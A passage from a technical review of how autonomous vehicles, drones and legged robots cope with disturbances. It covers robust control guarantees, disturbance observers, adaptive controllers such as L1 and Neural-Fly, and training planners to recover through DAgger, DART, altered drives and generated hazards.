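| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |

Several settings kept the truck at a safe distance but left 4 to 5 metres of extra space. Letting ε vary with h greatly improved the guarantee while the truck behaved much the same, as the second and fourth rows show.

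But even the best guarantee in the table does not exclude a collision. The safe distance is 2 metres when both vehicles are standing still, so h = −3.80 would mean that they overlap by 1.8 metres. The guarantees also did not predict the test results well. The truck came closest to the leader with the setting that had the strongest guarantee, and the setting that kept 22 metres to spare had a guarantee of only −40.50, so the researchers needed the road tests to find a good setting. They had also measured the disturbance bound of 4.5 m/s² on this truck during this manoeuvre, and a loaded trailer or wet brakes could cause a larger disturbance.

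### Reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the states the machine must avoid. The designer supplies a model, the limits on the commands and the disturbance, and a function l that is positive outside the unsafe region and negative inside it. For every state, a computer calculates the lowest value l will reach over a chosen time horizon if the controller does as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) describes this as a zero-sum game between control and disturbance. If the result is positive, the machine can stay safe from that state over the time horizon, and the calculation also gives the commands that keep it safe.

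A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second and can brake at 8 m/s². Without disturbances, it has to start braking at least 14.1 metres away. If a disturbance can reduce its deceleration by up to 2 m/s², the distance is 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.8 metres. If the reduction can be up to 4 m/s², the distance is 28.1 metres.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that the method gives the disturbance an information advantage by letting it respond instantly to the controller's actions. This makes the result conservative, since real wind doesn't react to steering.

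Most machines have no simple formula like the one for braking, so the computer has to calculate the result on a grid of states. At 100 grid points per variable, a model with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, calls direct use of the method intractable in most cases for this reason. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. The 2022 paper builds on DeepReach, which uses a neural network to approximate the result for larger models. The network can classify a dangerous state as safe, so someone has to check its errors before relying on it.

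### Where the bound comes from

The main objection to all these methods is that the guarantee holds only while the disturbance stays within the assumed bound. Disturbances from wind, ice and worn brakes have no known maximum, and the normally distributed noise that Canevaro and colleagues used has no maximum at all. A bound of three standard deviations would cover 99.7 per cent of the independent noise values, but at ten steps per second the steering noise would still exceed it about once every 37 seconds.

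A very wide bound makes the machine overly cautious. In the tube example, the plan can use 0.8 of the lane limit if w is at most 0.1, but only 0.4 if w can reach 0.3. If w can reach 0.5, the plan must stay exactly at the lane centre. The truck's most cautious setting doubled its following distance to about 50 metres, and in traffic other drivers would probably move into a gap that long.

An engineer can accept a bound that holds only with a known probability, for example by measuring n independent disturbances and taking the largest as the bound. The next disturbance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 values, so it exceeds the bound with probability 1/(n + 1). With 999 measurements, that is once in 1,000 steps on average, or every 100 seconds at ten steps per second. Reducing the rate to once an hour takes about 36,000 measurements. A small excess usually does little harm.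 If a single w of 0.15 occurs where the bound was 0.1, the deviation reaches at most 0.25 instead of 0.2, and the correction then halves the excess at each step. The probability calculation assumes that future disturbances resemble the measured ones and are independent of one another. Disturbances are not independent in a storm, where one strong gust tends to follow another.

Engineers can also learn the bound from data and adjust it. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) shifts and shrinks the tube as measurements come in, without recomputing it from scratch. If the wind on the car has stayed between 0.02 and 0.06, the deviation lies between 0.04 and 0.12, so the plan can go up to 0.88 instead of 0.8 on the side the wind pushes towards. But if the wind later returns to 0.1, the deviation can reach 0.2, and a plan at 0.88 can end at 1.08, outside the lane, which the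 original limit of 0.8 would have prevented.

*Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) derives the bound from the error of a learned model. The disturbance is at most

(α₁ + α₂·v̄)·δ̄

where δ̄ is a bound on the model's error, v̄ is the largest command and α₁ and α₂ are constants. With α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.5 and δ̄ = 0.05, for example, commands of up to 2 give a bound of 0.1, and commands of up to 4 give 0.15. A controller that acts more forcefully therefore has to allow for a larger disturbance. The paper proves that its bound covers every disturbance that can occur within the operating range, but it studied chaotic systems, not vehicles. For a vehicle, the proof would still depend on a trustworthy δ̄, and an unfamiliar surface or a damaged part may lie outside the range where anyone measured the model's error.

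A bound is easier to justify for parts of some machines. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator, Linear and Robust Model Predictive Control on a Two-Wheeled Inverted Pendulum*, cited here as *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026), limits the disturbance of a balancing machine to an input error of 0.075 volts. An engineer can measure such an error on a test bench, but it is much harder to measure everything a car may meet on a road.

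Another response is to choose a controller whose guarantee weakens gradually when the disturbance exceeds the bound. For the truck with ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, doubling the disturbance from 4.5 to 9 m/s² lowers the guaranteed minimum of h from −4.38 to about −6.8 metres. With a constant ε of 4, the same doubling would lower it from −202.5 to −810 metres. The theorem behind these numbers assumes that the controller can command any acceleration, but tyres and brakes limit how hard a real truck can brake, and a disturbance of 9 m/s² could cancel nearly all of its braking.

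## Estimating a disturbance and adapting to it during operation

A robust controller must allow for the largest disturbance within its bound, even when the actual disturbance is small. Adaptive control estimates the disturbance during operation and corrects for it. One of the simplest ways to do this is with a disturbance observer. According to *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications* (Sariyildiz, Oboe and Ohnishi, 2019), Kouhei Ohnishi proposed the method for electric motors in 1983.

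### The disturbance observer

Take the car in the wind from the previous section, with x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), and let y(k) be the measured distance from the lane centre. At every step, the controller does the following:

1. It predicts the new position from the last measurement and the last command, as y(k−1) + u(k−1).
2. It subtracts the prediction from the new measurement. The difference r(k) = y(k) − y(k−1) − u(k−1) equals the wind's push w(k−1) if the sensor is exact.
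3. It filters the difference to get an estimate of the wind: ŵ(k) = (1 − β)·ŵ(k−1) + β·r(k), where β is between 0 and 1.
4. It subtracts the estimate from the next command: u(k) = −0.5·y(k) − ŵ(k).

Suppose β is 0.5 and a steady wind starts pushing the car sideways by 10 centimetres per step. After one step the car is 10 centimetres off centre. The wind estimate rises to 5 centimetres per step, then 7.5, then 8.75. By the eighth step the offset is below 1 centimetre. Integral action needed twelve steps under the same wind.

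A larger β corrects faster but lets more sensor noise through. If each position measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, every r(k) contains two of these errors, and the observer's wind estimate includes them. The table shows the effect of β on this car.

| β | Largest offset in steady wind | Steps until below 1 cm | Typical wander from sensor noise | Actuator strength that makes the loop unstable |
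|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no observer) | 20 cm | never | 1.2 cm | 4.0 times the model |
| 0.1 | 15 cm | 31 | 1.4 cm | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | 10 cm | 8 | 2.1 cm | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 10 cm | 5 | 3.1 cm | 1.6 times |

The last column shows another drawback of a faster observer. If the steering moves the car further than the model predicts, the observer treats the extra movement as wind and corrects for it as well. Sariyildiz and his co-authors see an advantage in handling model errors and outside forces together, because one simple model can then serve for a complicated machine. But a fast observer tolerates less error in the model. *A Guide to Design Disturbance Observer-based Motion Control Systems in Discrete-time Domain* (2021) also shows a digital controller becoming unstable as its observer gets faster. *Design Constraints of Disturbance Observer-based Motion Control Systems* (2022) adds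 that engineers can miss such problems if they analyse the controller as though it worked continuously instead of in steps.

### L1 adaptive control

An older approach, model reference adaptive control, simulates an ideal machine and compares it with the real one to estimate and cancel disturbances. Fast adaptation produces rapidly changing commands that can shake the machine, so engineers have to keep the adaptation slow, as *Geometric L1 Adaptive Attitude Control for a Quadrotor Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2019) explains. L1 adaptive control removes these rapid changes with a low-pass filter between the estimate and the command.

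In *L1Quad*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built such a controller for a 0.63-kilogram quadrotor drone. Every 2.5 milliseconds, it compares the drone's predicted velocity and rotation with the measured values and calculates the unknown force and torque that would explain the error. Over such a short interval, even a small error implies a large force. If noise changes the measured speed by 1 centimetre per second, the controller calculates a false acceleration of about 4 m/s². The filter on the thrust passes only 7 per cent of this, or 0.3 m/s², to the next command. A real force persists, so the filter passes 63 per cent of it within 33 milliseconds.

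The estimate can therefore be as fast as the processor allows without making the commands erratic, but the filter limits how fast the drone can cancel a disturbance. Wu and colleagues note that a faster filter reduces errors but also makes the controller less robust, so engineers still face the trade-off in the table when they choose the filter.

The researchers prove that the drone stays within a tube around its planned path if the disturbance and its rate of change are bounded and the part of the disturbance that the controller cannot cancel directly is small enough. The controller doesn't need these bounds as inputs. The proof assumes noise-free measurements, and the model omits the motors' response.

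In indoor flights, the L1 controller handled eleven kinds of disturbance with one set of parameters. With a quarter of one propeller cut off, the drone flew a circle with a typical error of 4.5 centimetres, but it crashed without the L1 part. When the researchers hung 300 grams under one motor, L1 control left a steady error of 0.7 centimetres, compared with 2 centimetres for a controller with integral action, and settled in about half the time. With 100 grams, the steady errors were almost the same (0.4 and 0.3 centimetres). L1 control had the clearest advantage when disturbances changed quickly. For example, when heavy weights swung from the drone on a cord, it crashed in some flights with the integral controller.

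The same study tested an adaptive controller that assumes a pattern for the disturbance and estimates only its strength. It had the smallest error of any controller tested when the researchers gave it the exact pattern of the force they were injecting. The error grew when the frequencies were off by 4.5 per cent, and the drone crashed when the timing was off by an eighth of a cycle. Engineers can rarely specify such a pattern for wind.

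### Neural-Fly

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, learned the patterns from flight data. They write the unexplained force on the drone as

f ≈ φ(position, velocity, attitude…)·a

where φ is a neural network that stays fixed in flight and a is a list of 12 coefficients that depend on the wind. The network describes how air forces vary with the drone's motion, and the coefficients determine how to mix its outputs in the present wind.

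To train the network φ, the researchers flew a drone for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. A drone leans into the wind, so φ could learn to recognise each training wind from the lean and memorise the corresponding forces. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second network to predict the wind from φ's outputs, and trained φ to predict the forces while making the second network's task difficult.

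In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted force φ·â from its command and updates the estimated coefficients â 50 times a second. The rule is

rate of change of â = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s

The first term pulls the coefficients towards zero, which prevents them from drifting when the data contain little information. The second term changes the coefficients whenever the predicted force differs from y, the measured unexplained force. The last term responds to s, which combines the drone's errors in position and velocity. R reflects the noise in the force measurement, and P sets the size of the updates and adjusts automatically in flight.

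The researchers flew figures of eight in a wind tunnel. INDI, one of the methods they compared, estimates the unexplained force directly, without learned patterns. The table gives mean position errors in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral action | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
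| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including winds twice as strong as those in its training, but its advantage over INDI shrank from 54 per cent in still air to 14 per cent in the strongest wind. L1 may have done poorly in strong wind partly because all the controllers ran at 50 steps per second, while Wu and colleagues ran theirs at 400.

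O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks to a nonzero limit, which grows with the force that φ cannot represent, the measurement noise and the speed at which the wind changes. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind of up to 4.9 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres, about twice the error in a similar wind in the tunnel.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Disturbances to a walking robot are harder to describe as a single unknown force, because its feet touch the ground intermittently and may slip or sink. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a four-legged robot to infer how to change its walk, first with reinforcement learning in simulation and then with supervised learning.

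The walking policy is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which supplies 17 numbers that a real robot would lack: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network compresses these into eight numbers, which the policy uses as an additional input as it learns to walk. The researchers then train an adaptation module to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of joint movements and commands. The training walks use the module's own imperfect estimates, as in DAgger, so it also encounters the stumbles those estimates cause. On the real robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the module ten times.

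In simulation, the researchers widened the ranges of load, friction and motor strength slightly beyond those in training and changed the conditions about once a second. RMA succeeded in 73.5 per cent of episodes. The same policy succeeded in 76.2 per cent when given the true eight numbers instead of estimates, so perfect estimates would have prevented few of the failures. A policy trained across the same range of conditions without any estimate (domain randomisation) succeeded in 62.4 per cent, and one that estimated the 17 physical numbers directly succeeded in only 56.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues explain that different physical causes can have the same effect on the robot's motion, and the policy only needs an estimate that leads to the right action.

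The researchers then ran the policy on a 12-kilogram Unitree A1 without further training. The robot carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although training loads had not exceeded 6 kilograms. It crossed an oily patch in 90 per cent of runs and walked down hiking-trail stairs in 70 per cent, even though its training had not included stairs. With adaptation switched off and a load of more than 8 kilograms, it rarely fell but did not move forward. Most indoor success rates are based on only five trials each. The robot had no camera, and sudden drops or several blocked legs could still make it fall.

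### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) reports that the same model of robot carried 13.6 kilograms on flat ground and 11.34 kilograms on rough ground, using an adaptive predictive controller that was not given either weight in advance. This is only slightly more than the robot carried with RMA in 2021, though the tests were not identical.

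A moving load is more difficult. *Beyond Robustness* (2025) found that training for robustness alone was not enough when a heavy load rolled or slid on a robot's back. A policy that estimated the load's behaviour steadied the load after some adjustment. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tested a real robot with 2.5 or 5 kilograms added or with its joints restricted. Over ten trials per condition, the robot walked longer and straighter with adaptation, but occasionally failed in the most extreme settings.

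The largest improvement came from a slower method. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a robot failed every trial with a 15-kilogram load and every trial on oiled plastic. The researchers collected about 30 minutes of data for each condition, used it to correct their learned model of the robot, and retrained the policy in the corrected model. Success then rose to 80 per cent with the load and 100 per cent on the oil, over five trials each. This method helps when an operator knows about a new load beforehand, but not when a robot steps onto oil unexpectedly.

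*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) adjusted 100 parameters, about 1 per cent of a neural network's weights, while a real quadrotor carried 35 per cent extra mass. Position errors fell by 21 per cent on one path and 26 per cent on another. The controller already included incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which itself compensates for disturbances, so there was probably less error left to remove. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) found that adaptation made a difference of only 1.9 per cent when the original model fitted well, and helped more as the wind made the model less accurate.

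### Where adaptation fails

Some disturbances act in a direction the actuators cannot directly oppose. A quadrotor's propellers push only along its own vertical axis, so it has to tilt before it can resist a side wind. Wu and colleagues' controller estimates side forces but leaves them out of its L1 correction. Neural-Fly uses its estimate of them to request a different tilt, but the drone needs time to reach it. Similarly, a car pushed sideways by a crosswind has to turn before it can move back.

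A disturbance can also be too strong for the motors to counter. O'Connell and colleagues' drone can produce a thrust of 2.2 times its weight. To stay at the same height, it needs a vertical force equal to its weight, which leaves a horizontal force of at most √(2.2² − 1) = 1.96 times its weight to resist the wind. If it carries a load as heavy as itself, this falls to √(2.2² − 2²) = 0.92 times its own weight. A wind that pushes harder than this carries the drone away, however accurate the estimate is. O'Connell and colleagues leave the behaviour near these limits to future work. When the motors reach their limit, or saturate, a simple disturbance observer can make the problem worse. If it calculates the disturbance from the commanded thrust, it counts the thrust the motors failed to deliver as part of the disturbance, and the controller then commands still more. Engineers can avoid this by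 giving the observer the thrust the motors can deliver.

An estimator corrects fast-changing disturbances poorly because its information is always slightly old. The thrust filter in *L1Quad* leaves uncorrected about a fifth of a disturbance that oscillates once a second, but 72 per cent of one that oscillates five times a second. If a disturbance is independent from step to step, like one of the noise types Canevaro and colleagues used, using its last value as the estimate and subtracting that from the next makes the typical error 41 per cent larger, because this combines two unrelated errors. For their drifting noise, the same subtraction at steps of a tenth of a second would make the typical error 40 per cent smaller.

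Sometimes the machine's motion contains too little information to identify the cause. A car driving straight at constant speed needs only small tyre forces, which both ice and dry asphalt can supply, so its controller gets almost no information about the available grip until the car brakes or turns. If the ice lets it brake at only 1 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 112 metres, eight times as far as at 8 m/s². RMA has the same limitation. In the recorded run over oil, its estimate changed only after the robot's feet had begun to slip. A machine could test the ground by deliberately varying its motion, but it would then follow its path less accurately.

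Semantic shift does not change the forces on the vehicle, so a disturbance estimator cannot detect it. When a police officer raises a hand or a row of cones closes the lane, the car's measured motion still agrees with the model, and the estimated disturbance stays near zero. If the planner has chosen a path through the cones, a better adaptive controller will only follow that path more accurately.

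## Training a planner to recover

A planner can learn to choose better paths if its training includes situations that have started to go wrong, but recordings of good drivers contain few of them. Engineers can add such situations by asking an expert driver to correct the planner's mistakes, by disturbing the expert's driving, by altering recorded drives, or by varying the conditions in a simulator.

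### Asking the expert about the planner's mistakes

DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the engineers train a first planner on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The planner drives. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken, but the car carries out the planner's action.
3. The engineers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new planner on everything.
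4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 and keep the planner that does best in a final test.

Each round therefore tests a planner on the states it reaches itself, which the T²ε bound leaves out. Let ε_N be the lowest error rate any single planner could achieve on the combined data from all N rounds. Ross and colleagues show that the planners' average error rate, each on its own round, exceeds ε_N by an amount that approaches zero as N grows. At least one planner does no worse than the average, so its error rate on the states it reaches itself is close to ε_N.

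To convert this error rate into a cost, suppose the planner drives the first t steps of a trip and the expert drives the rest. Letting the planner drive one more step changes the expected cost only if the two would have acted differently at that step, and then raises it by at most u. After T such extensions the planner drives the whole trip, so its extra cost is at most uTε_N, plus a constant that does not grow with T. This bound is linear in T as long as the expert can recover from a wrong action within a few steps, which keeps u small.

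The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. It also assumes that the training error is strongly convex, so training has a single, clearly best solution. The linear controllers in the paper's tests can meet this condition, but neural networks generally do not. ε_N also has to be small. If the expert uses information that the planner lacks, as PDM-Lite does in CARLA, it may be impossible for any planner to match the expert's actions, in which case more rounds will not help.

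Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for the game's images. A controller trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because most of them were alike and did not show how to recover. After five rounds of DAgger, each adding about 1,000 examples, the controller almost never fell, and after 15 rounds it never fell. In another game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance. Its imitator often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position that did not appear in the expert's recordings.

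DAgger is harder to use on a real machine. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) points out that labelling is tedious for people, repeated retraining takes a lot of computation, and a poor early policy can lead the robot into dangerous situations.

### Disturbing the expert

DART avoids these problems by leaving the expert in control and adding noise to the expert's commands. The expert then has to correct the resulting errors, and the recordings show how. The procedure sets the noise to resemble the errors the robot will make:

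1. The expert gives some demonstrations, and the engineers train a policy on them.
2. They compare the policy's commands with the expert's on demonstrations that they did not use for training. The differences show how large the errors are and which commands they affect.
3. They scale these errors up or down to match their guess of the final policy's error, and add random noise of the same size and pattern to the expert's commands in the next demonstrations. The robot executes the noisy command, but the training data pair each situation with the command the expert intended.
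4. They retrain the policy on all the demonstrations, and can then repeat steps 2 and 3.

For example, if a driving policy errs by about two degrees in steering but hardly at all in braking, nearly all the noise goes into the steering.

Laskey and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated walking and running machines. DART performed as well as DAgger on all of them, and on the most complex, a humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80 per cent less than the expert. Noise of a fixed size, spread equally over all commands, performed poorly and led to unsafe policies. DART's noise differed from this noise in both size and pattern, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

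Four people taught a real Toyota robot to push groceries aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each gave ten demonstrations without noise, then 30 more with each method. Policies trained without noise succeeded in 49 per cent of trials. Noise with three times the measured squared error raised this to 79 per cent, while noise with six times the error raised it only to 72 per cent. The researchers suggest that the stronger noise may have been too difficult for the people to handle. Their theory assumes that noise does not change how the expert acts, which is less certain for people than for software.

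Zhang and colleagues' theorem supports the use of noisy demonstrations. They add that an optimal expert may never deviate in the directions in which errors grow fastest, in which case more recordings of flawless driving would not help.

### Committing to several actions

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with action chunking, a learned policy's behaviour stays stable if the machine is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough. A one-variable calculation shows why chunk length matters.

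Suppose the machine by itself removes a fifth of any deviation e at each step. A flawed imitator responds to the deviation with a command that adds 0.3e. If the imitator observes the deviation afresh at every step, the deviation becomes 0.8e + 0.3e = 1.1e after one step and grows by 10 per cent per step, reaching about 45 times its original size after 40 steps.

Now suppose the imitator plans a chunk of n commands from one look, and its error fades by a fifth from each command to the next, as an expert's correction would. At the end of the chunk, the deviation is

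0.8ⁿ · (1 + 0.375n) · e

For n = 2 this is 1.12e, so the deviation still grows with a chunk that short. For n = 5 it is 0.94e, and for n = 8 it is 0.67e. Five chunks of eight commands cover the same 40 steps and reduce the deviation to 14 per cent of its original size. The improvement comes entirely from the machine's own stability, which a car in its lane lacks.

### Altering recorded drives

Engineers can also create deviations after the drive is over. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a planner at Waymo on about 60 days of recorded driving. The planner receives a drawing of the scene from above, with other road users as boxes, so moving the car only requires a new drawing. For some of the recorded segments, the researchers did the following:

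1. They moved the car's position in the middle of the segment by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees.
2. They fitted a smooth path through the original start, the new position and the original end, and discarded paths with bends that were too sharp.
3. They trained the planner on these paths with a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that it would learn to return to the lane without learning to swerve out of it.

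Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. The researchers kept them and added a penalty for predicted collisions:

collision penalty = average over all pixels of B · O

B is the predicted probability that the car will cover the pixel, and O is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. The penalty soon stops having an effect on normal recordings, because nobody crashes in them. The altered paths add artificial collisions for it to act on. A similar penalty discourages leaving the road.

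On such a path, the penalty discourages the movement the planner is supposed to copy. In the final version, the researchers therefore switched off imitation for a random half of the examples and used only the penalties and related tasks to train on those. They also hid the car's past positions in half of the examples. Otherwise the planner could learn to stop at a stop sign only if it was already slowing down.

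They tested five versions in closed loop, with 20 simulated scenarios of each kind:

| Version | Parked car ahead | Displaced start before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Collided in about half, sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
| With altered paths | Collided in about half | Recovered in the slower half |
| With altered paths and penalties | Collided in about half | Recovered in the slower half |
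| Same, with less weight on imitation | Collided in about half | Always recovered |
| Same, with imitation switched off at random | Collided in 10% | Always recovered |

The fourth version recovered from every displaced start but still hit the parked car about half the time, so learning to return to the lane did not teach it to avoid obstacles. The last version was the best at both, but when it approached a slow car at high speed, it twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. This version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, although Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

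Displaced starts have since become common in training, but they do not protect a planner against continuing disturbances. PLUTO, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF were all trained with them and still lost between a third and a half of their scores under strong correlated noise in tests by Canevaro and colleagues, possibly because a displaced start moves the car off course only once. Suppose a planner removes a tenth of its offset from the lane centre at each step, and the largest offset in its training was 50 centimetres. Starting from that offset, it gets within 10 centimetres of the centre after 16 steps. But if something pushes the car 10 centimetres in the same direction at every step, the planner settles a metre off centre, twice the largest offset in its training. Correlated noise eventually changes direction, but it can push the car again before it has recovered.

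### Varying the simulator

In domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulated world so widely that the real one should fall within the range. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass, motor strength and sensor delay. For policies that use cameras, it also varies colours, textures and lighting. The policy does not receive these values, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range.

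Training on a wider range of conditions prepares a policy for more real situations but can make it overly cautious. Suppose a car can see obstacles 50 metres ahead. If its brakes and the road allow at least 4 m/s² of deceleration, it can stop in time from 20 metres per second. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², it can stop in time only from 10 metres per second or less. If training includes such ice and penalises collisions far more than lost time, a policy that cannot recognise ice will learn to drive at 10 metres per second even on dry roads.

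A policy that can estimate the conditions does not have to compromise in this way. That may be why Kumar and colleagues' adaptation module did better in simulation than domain randomisation alone, although their tests measured success rather than how cautiously the robot moved.

Randomisation also varies only what its designers have listed. If they vary friction but give all four wheels the same value, the policy is never trained to brake with two wheels on ice, when the car would turn towards the side with more grip.

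### Learning by trial and error

The methods described so far require someone to provide the correct action or choose the deviations. Reinforcement learning requires neither, because the planner tries different actions and gets into trouble as a result.

Jaeger and colleagues reward the planner CaRL for progress along the route and end the episode after a crash. For example, an exploratory steering action might send the car towards the kerb after 20 per cent of the route. The planner can still earn the reward for the remaining 80 per cent if it steers back, but it earns nothing more if it crashes. Training makes actions that led to a higher total reward more likely, so the planner learns to steer back without expert demonstrations.

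A planner that crashes early earns little, so it must learn to correct its own errors to earn a high reward. As it improves, it reaches later parts of the route and makes new mistakes there. The simulator can generate this experience for as long as the engineers can pay for the computation, whereas a planner trained by imitation depends on what people have recorded. The simple reward is also easier to specify than a long list of desirable manoeuvres.

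CaRL's small loss under noise is consistent with the idea that exploration teaches recovery, but CaRL differs from the other planners in other ways too. To isolate the effect of exploration, researchers could train two copies of the same network, one by imitation with displaced starts and one by reinforcement learning, then test both under the same noise.

Through exploration, CaRL can learn to recover only from situations its simulator can produce. If other road users in the simulator never fall off a bicycle or drive on the wrong side of the road, the planner will not learn to respond to these events, however many mistakes of its own it makes.

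### Generating hazards

Drivers rarely have to swerve or brake at the last moment, and engineers cannot safely stage such events in traffic. The method in *CriticalScenes* generates them from ordinary recordings instead:

1. Software reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions from its camera images, with each vehicle as a separate movable object.
2. It picks a point that the recording car will reach 5 to 15 seconds later, and a vehicle that the cameras saw from enough angles to look realistic in a new position.
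3. It calculates a drivable path that brings this vehicle to the chosen point at the same moment as the car. If it finds none, it can place the vehicle there as a stationary obstacle.
4. It calculates a way to avoid the collision by swerving or braking, and rejects hazards for which it finds no suitable response.
5. It renders the new camera images, and a neural network repairs visible defects. Automatic checks and a person then remove bad scenes.

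From 53 recorded scenes, the researchers made 1,060 attempts and accepted 188 hazards, at an average of about 20 minutes of computing each. They used 100 of these hazards and 100 real scenes to continue training UniAD and SparseDrive, two planners that work from camera images. They tested both planners on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark of imminent collisions, with 2,000 runs for each version. The benchmark uses different reconstruction software, so the planners could not do well merely by adapting to the look of the training images.

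SparseDrive chooses from a set of 18 template trajectories, and the researchers added nine more based on the generated evasive manoeuvres. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Planner | All runs | Frontal | Stationary obstacle | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before | 66.7 | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 |
| UniAD, after | 65.2 | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 |
| SparseDrive, before | 52.7 | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 |
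| SparseDrive, new templates only | 57.0 | 74.0 | 61.0 | 36.0 |
| SparseDrive, after | 28.2 | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half. Adding the new templates without training made it worse, so the templates alone do not explain the improvement. The researchers report the version from the second round of training because closed-loop performance declined after that. If they measured this decline on the same benchmark, the 28.2 per cent figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

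UniAD improved by only 1.5 percentage points, which would be no larger than the standard error even if all 2,000 runs were independent. Yet in an open-loop test on 20 generated hazards from scenes kept out of training, the average distance between its planned position and the reference after three seconds had fallen from 16.77 to 1.99 metres. The researchers suggest that SparseDrive benefited more because it had explicit templates for evasive manoeuvres, but they did not test this.

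The training may also have affected SparseDrive's normal driving. On ordinary recordings, its distance from the human driver's path after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its rate of predicted collisions rose from 0.23 to 0.34 per cent. These are open-loop results, so they don't show whether it now drives worse in normal traffic.

Other researchers have generated hazards to test planners without retraining them. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a traffic model learned from recordings and steered one vehicle to cut in and brake near the test car. In 25 hand-picked nuPlan scenes, this lowered Diffusion Planner's score from 80.49 to 67.29. A modified version scored higher than the original without the hazard (84.65) but lower with it (53.96). Both planners responded only by slowing down and never tried to steer around the other vehicle.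 Recordings of human driving contain few evasive manoeuvres, which may be why planners that imitate them do not attempt any.

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation*, edited driving videos and measured how often a planner's proposed path would cause a collision within three seconds. The rate was 0.76 per cent on the original videos and 1.32 per cent on generated copies with no deliberate changes, so the generated images alone made planning harder. Changing the appearance of objects raised the rate to 1.64 per cent, and changing the layout and movement of other road users raised it to 5.28 per cent. The test was open-loop, but it suggests that hazards should vary the behaviour of other road users as well as their appearance.

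Generated hazards also reflect the choices of the generator's designers. *CriticalScenes* includes only vehicles as threats, in crossing and head-on situations, so it would not teach a planner to avoid a deer or a falling ladder. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their generator generalises poorly to kinds of object missing from its training data, such as animals.

### Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to another?

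Robustness to one disturbance seems to carry over to similar ones. Canevaro and colleagues found that the planners they tested ranked in the same order under both types of noise. Kumar and colleagues' robot coped with heavier loads than any in its training. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that training on artificially corrupted images also helped in real sun glare.

There is less evidence that learning to recover from one kind of disturbance helps with another, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. One version of ChauffeurNet recovered from every displaced start but often hit a parked car. UniAD's extra training reduced collisions with stationary obstacles but not with moving ones. CaRL did best both under noise and in unfamiliar cities, but results from a single planner are not enough to show that one ability produced the other.

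Training for one disturbance can even make a machine less robust to another. Suppose a controller removes a fixed share g of the offset that it measured d steps earlier. It remains stable only if

g < 2·cos(πd/(2d + 1))

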